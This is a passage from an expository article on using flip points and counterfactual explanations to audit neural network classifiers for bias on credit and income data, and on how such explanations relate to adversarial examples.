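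The results go into a short, plain-language report that lists changes that would leave the decision as it is and changes that would reverse it, including the smallest overall. Claims that the decision would not change are harder to support, because a failed search over a group of features does not prove that no flip exists.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary tried this on data from the credit-scoring company FICO, which describe 10,459 people with 23 features and label each person a good or bad risk. They dropped three features that were nearly combinations of the others, then trained a network that reached 72.9% accuracy on test data. It rated the first applicant a bad risk. None of the 20 features could change this result alone, and only 29 of the 190 pairs could. With every feature free, five changed noticeably:

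| Feature | Applicant 1 | Closest flip, fractions allowed | Closest flip, whole-number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age of accounts (months) | 84 | 105.6 | 111.2 |
| Satisfactory accounts | 20 | 24.1 | 24 |
| Months since last late payment | 2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Accounts opened in last 12 months | 1 | 1.7 | 2 |
| Revolving debt (% of limit) | 33 | 19.4 | 8.5 |

Reducing revolving debt is sensible advice, but other parts of this flip make no sense. The applicant has 23 accounts in total, and this number stays almost the same, yet the flip requires 24 satisfactory accounts. It also requires a more recent late payment. The FICO data use negative codes for special cases, including −7 for people with no late payments, so the network may have learned that lower values are better. One of the group flips is also impossible, because it requires an average account age above 179 months while the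 oldest account is under 110 months old.

A second audit used records of 30,000 credit-card clients. The network was 81.8% accurate and predicted that the first client, a 24-year-old woman with a $20,000 limit and a current bill of $3,913, would default. Any one of four changes would reverse this:

- a credit limit of $118,040
- a payment two months earlier of $24,750 instead of $689
- an education category of "other"
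- a current bill of −$2,310,000

The last of these would mean that the bank owed her more than two million dollars. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary argue that a bill of zero should be enough to rule out a default, and that the network never learned this because the training data contain no such examples. The size of the number also shows that the network relies very little on the current bill for this client. The accuracy figure did not reveal this problem.

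### An effect of race that the softmax score hid

The Adult Income audit looked at a 25-year-old Black man with an 11th-grade education who worked 40 hours a week as a machine operator. The network correctly predicted, with a softmax score of 0.9989, that he earned no more than $50,000. Changing only his race moved the score by at most 0.0007, which makes the network look racially neutral.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary then compared his closest flip points with his race set to Black and to Asian. They did this first with his education free to change and then with it fixed:

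| Race | Education | Age at flip | Weekly hours at flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | free to change | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| Asian | free to change | 29.9 | 42.3 |
| Black | fixed at 11th grade | 41.9 | 44.3 |
| Asian | fixed at 11th grade | 32.4 | 42.4 |

All four flips also made him a married man working in tech support. Race made little difference when his education could change, but when it was held fixed, the Black version of the man had to be nine and a half years older than the Asian version to reach the boundary.

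The first test missed this partly because softmax compresses large score gaps. A softmax output of 0.9989 corresponds to a gap of 6.8, and a drop of 0.0007 would lower the gap to 6.3, so race could have closed 7% of the gap while barely changing the output. Comparing the gaps would have been a better first test, although it would not have shown that the effect depends on education.

The ages come from local searches, which often returned flip points that were too far away on the Adult Income data, so a better search might find a flip at a lower age for the Black version. An auditor could check this by taking the Asian flip point, setting the race to Black and running the network at each age from 32 to 42. Even if the result holds, it concerns one man, so the auditor would need to repeat the comparison for many people to learn how common the effect is.

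### Patterns across many inputs

To study a group, the auditor stacks the flip directions into a table with one row per person and one column per feature. Principal component analysis finds the combination of features along which the directions vary most. Pivoted QR ranks the features by repeatedly picking the column that is farthest from any linear combination of the columns already picked.

Principal component analysis and pivoted QR can give different impressions of the same model. In the tumour example, the flip direction of every benign tumour is a multiple of (3, 4) unless the limits of the scales restrict it. Principal component analysis finds this combination. Pivoted QR picks irregularity first and then ranks size as adding nothing, because the size column is exactly three quarters of the irregularity column. But size changes in every flip, so a low rank does not show that a model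 does not use a feature.

In the FICO audit, pivoted QR assigned the external risk estimate no influence. To confirm that, an auditor would have to check that the feature's column is close to zero. The ranking also depends on the features' units, because pivoted QR picks the longest column first.

Counting how often a feature changes is easier to interpret. In the first Adult Income network, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found that 11% of the closest flip points for people on low incomes changed sex from female to male, while 0.2% changed it from male to female. In a later network, 40% of the women from Mexico had a flip point that changed their sex to male, while fewer than 1% of the men from Mexico had one that changed theirs to female.

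The credit-card network is harder to interpret. Only about 0.5% of its closest flips changed gender. *Debugging Trained Machine Learning Models Using Flip Points* (O'Leary and Yousefzadeh, 2019) reports that female-to-male changes were five times as common as the reverse. But this was true for flips both towards and away from default, so the network did not consistently favour either gender.

For images, a group of flip directions can be informative even when a single one is not. A ship that the network mistook for a plane looks the same as its closest flip point, and Yousefzadeh had to magnify the difference 50 times to make it visible. But in the first principal component of the flip directions for all the misclassified ships, the pixels with the largest weights often covered the ship's prow. Yousefzadeh concluded that the training images were biased towards ships pointing to the bottom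 left, and suggested adding mirror images, but did not report trying this.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also note that the flip directions of the misclassified images span only 162 dimensions for planes and 170 for ships, although each image has 2,304 features. These numbers are probably low only because there were few mistakes. A set of directions cannot span more dimensions than the number of directions in it, and 84.2% accuracy on 2,000 test images leaves about 316 mistakes in total.

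### Repairing a model by retraining

Adding flip points to the training data can correct mistakes, as in the MNIST experiment, and can also reduce a bias. O'Leary and Yousefzadeh deliberately created a bias by removing 70% of the clients under 35 from the credit-card training set. Age, the least influential feature in the original network, ranked third in the new one, and being younger counted against a client.

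They then selected the clients labelled in the training data as defaulting whose closest flip point had a higher age, and those labelled as not defaulting whose closest flip point had a lower age. They added these flip points to the training set with the clients' original labels. For example, if becoming older would have reversed a prediction of default, the added point trains the network to predict default for an older client with otherwise similar features too.

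After retraining, age ranked eleventh among the network's 28 inputs. It had not returned to last place, but it no longer had a significant weight in the first principal component. The repair did not reduce test accuracy, which was 80.83% before and 80.9% after, a difference of about two clients in a test set of 3,000.

O'Leary and Yousefzadeh warn that added data can have unintended consequences, but they checked the other influential features and found no change in the network's overall behaviour. They do not report how often the network gave different answers for clients who differed only in age, which would have measured the bias directly. They also did not try adding other points, such as extra copies of the remaining young clients, so it is unclear whether flip points work better.

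Yousefzadeh and O'Leary had earlier repaired an Adult Income network in which people from Mexico were the most likely to have a flip point with a different country of origin. They recomputed these people's flip points with the country fixed as Mexico and added the results to the training data. After retraining, Mexico no longer appeared in the first ten principal components, and accuracy rose by 0.05%.

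### When the closest flip is misleading

Rescaling a feature changes the flip direction as well as the distance. If we record the tumour's size on a scale from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10 and adjust the classifier to match, its predictions stay the same. But under l2 the closest flip now raises size by only 0.04 in the original units and irregularity by 4.97, so an explanation that previously involved both features now involves almost entirely irregularity.

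Scaling also affects what we can conclude about race. For one person with a high income, the closest flip in the 2019 Adult Income network changed race, type of employer and marital status, and barely changed working hours and investment income. Under that network's scaling, the three category changes account for about 95% of the squared distance. Because the scaling treated a change of category as a short distance, the flip is a reason to check how the network uses race, but it does not show that race matters more than working hours.

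A flip point that changes a person's race may not show that race affects the prediction. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, points out that an alternative input that is close but not the closest can include a change, such as a different gender, that has no effect on the prediction. Since a local search may return such a point, an auditor should restore each changed feature to its original value in turn and check whether the prediction still flips.

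Yousefzadeh and O'Leary would leave the choice of norm to specialists and use constraints to hold some features fixed. Two competent auditors could make different choices and so give the same person different explanations. A report to a loan applicant should therefore state which scales and constraints the auditor used.

Correlated features are another problem. Changing income while holding net worth fixed may produce a profile that fits no real person, and *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries* recommends finding such dependencies before choosing which features to vary. But dropping three redundant features from the FICO data did not prevent the impossible flips. Even the possible changes in applicant 1's flip conflict with each other. The average age of a fixed set of accounts rises by only one month each month, so going from 84 to 111.2 months takes more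 than two years, and opening another account lowers the average.

A 2021 proposal is to compare flip points with the training data and reject any that fall outside its distribution. This would catch the bill of −$2,310,000 and the applicant with more satisfactory accounts than total accounts. It would also leave some people without an explanation, unless the search continued for a flip point that resembled real data. A rejected flip point would still be useful to the developer, because it shows that the boundary near that person runs through a region with no training data.

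Even a plausible flip shows only what would change the model's output, and the same change may not affect the real outcome. In one of Freiesleben's examples, a loan applicant could win approval by earning €5,000 more a year and having one loan fewer, or by claiming two more pets than she has. The model's decision depends on the pets as much as on the salary, but owning pets wouldn't help her repay the loan. Similarly, the Adult Income network may associate tech support with high incomes, but that doesn't mean this man would earn more if he changed jobs.

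### Explanations and adversarial examples

If nobody can see the change that flips a classification, that change is in practice an adversarial example, so researchers have asked how adversarial examples differ from counterfactual explanations. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that the two are formally equivalent and differ in what the features mean to people. A change in salary can explain a decision because people understand what salary means, but they can't interpret slight changes to a thousand pixels in the same way.

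Freiesleben disagrees that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are the same, because an adversarial example must be misclassified and a counterfactual need not be. A perfect classifier would therefore have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. In the tumour example, a flip towards "malignant" is a fair explanation if a tumour just past the boundary would be malignant, and an adversarial example if it would still be benign.

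Closest flips are usually adversarial for images and less often so for tabular data. One reason is that real images fill a tiny part of the input space, and images of different classes lie far apart. The nearest input with a different label is therefore probably unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier is unreliable on such inputs. Tabular data has fewer features with simpler relationships, and the search often changes only a few of them. Some closest flips for tabular data are still adversarial, as the FICO examples show.

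Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared counterfactual methods with adversarial attacks on a neural network trained on the Adult Income data. They ranked the features by how each method changed them. The ranking from the counterfactual method of Wachter and colleagues had an average correlation of 0.92 with the Carlini-Wagner attack's ranking and 0.93 with DeepFool's. They let every feature change and used the l2 norm throughout, so constraints or a norm that favours few changes might reduce the agreement.

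They also proved that the methods agree exactly for linear scores under suitable settings, though one of the settings they print is wrong. If the score has weight vector $w$ and must change by $m$, the counterfactual method with distance weight $\lambda$ makes the change

$$\delta = \frac{m}{\lambda + \|w\|_2^2}\, w.$$

The shortest change that reaches the target is $m\,w/\|w\|_2^2$, so the two are equal only when $\lambda$ is zero. Pawelczyk and colleagues give a nonzero value for $\lambda$ instead, but their conclusion holds in the limit as $\lambda$ goes to zero.

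Searching through a generative model of the data can produce more plausible counterfactuals. The model learns to turn short codes into realistic inputs, and the method looks for the smallest change to an input's code that flips the prediction. On the same Adult Income network, the changes from one such method had correlations of only 0.70 with those from Carlini-Wagner and 0.63 with those from DeepFool. The correlation with an attack that also uses a generative model was 0.98, so staying close to the data does not by itself distinguish explanations from attacks. The method also minimizes the distance between codes, which is not the boundary distance, and its result depends on how well the generative model has learned the data.

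### Training a model to have plausible flips

Another approach is to train the classifier so that its nearest flips make sense. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) generate counterfactuals throughout training. They raise the network's target-class score for real examples of that class and lower it for the counterfactuals, which makes the network less likely to assign unrealistic inputs to the class. They also use half-finished counterfactuals as adversarial examples.

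To protect a feature such as age, the method gives the real example the same age as the counterfactual before comparing them. An unrealistic age then carries no penalty, so training favors plausible changes in the other features. Altmeyer and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the data, this reduces a linear classifier's reliance on the protected feature.

Their results on three sets of personal data, compared with ordinary training, were mixed. The cost is the l1 size of the change needed to flip a prediction while age stays fixed:

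| Data | Fall in average distance from counterfactuals to real examples | Change in cost | Sensitivity to age, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.2% (not significant) | −4% (not significant) | 0.74, 0.48 |
| Credit-card clients | 10.1% | +18% | 0.20, 0.00 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10.7% | −66% | 0.16, 0.71 |

For the credit-card clients, the network almost stopped using age, but people needed larger changes in their other features to reverse a decision. On Give Me Some Credit, another lending dataset, reversing a decision became much easier, but the network relied more on age. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest that the Adult Income results were weak because the data have many categorical features, which made it hard to generate enough valid counterfactuals during training.
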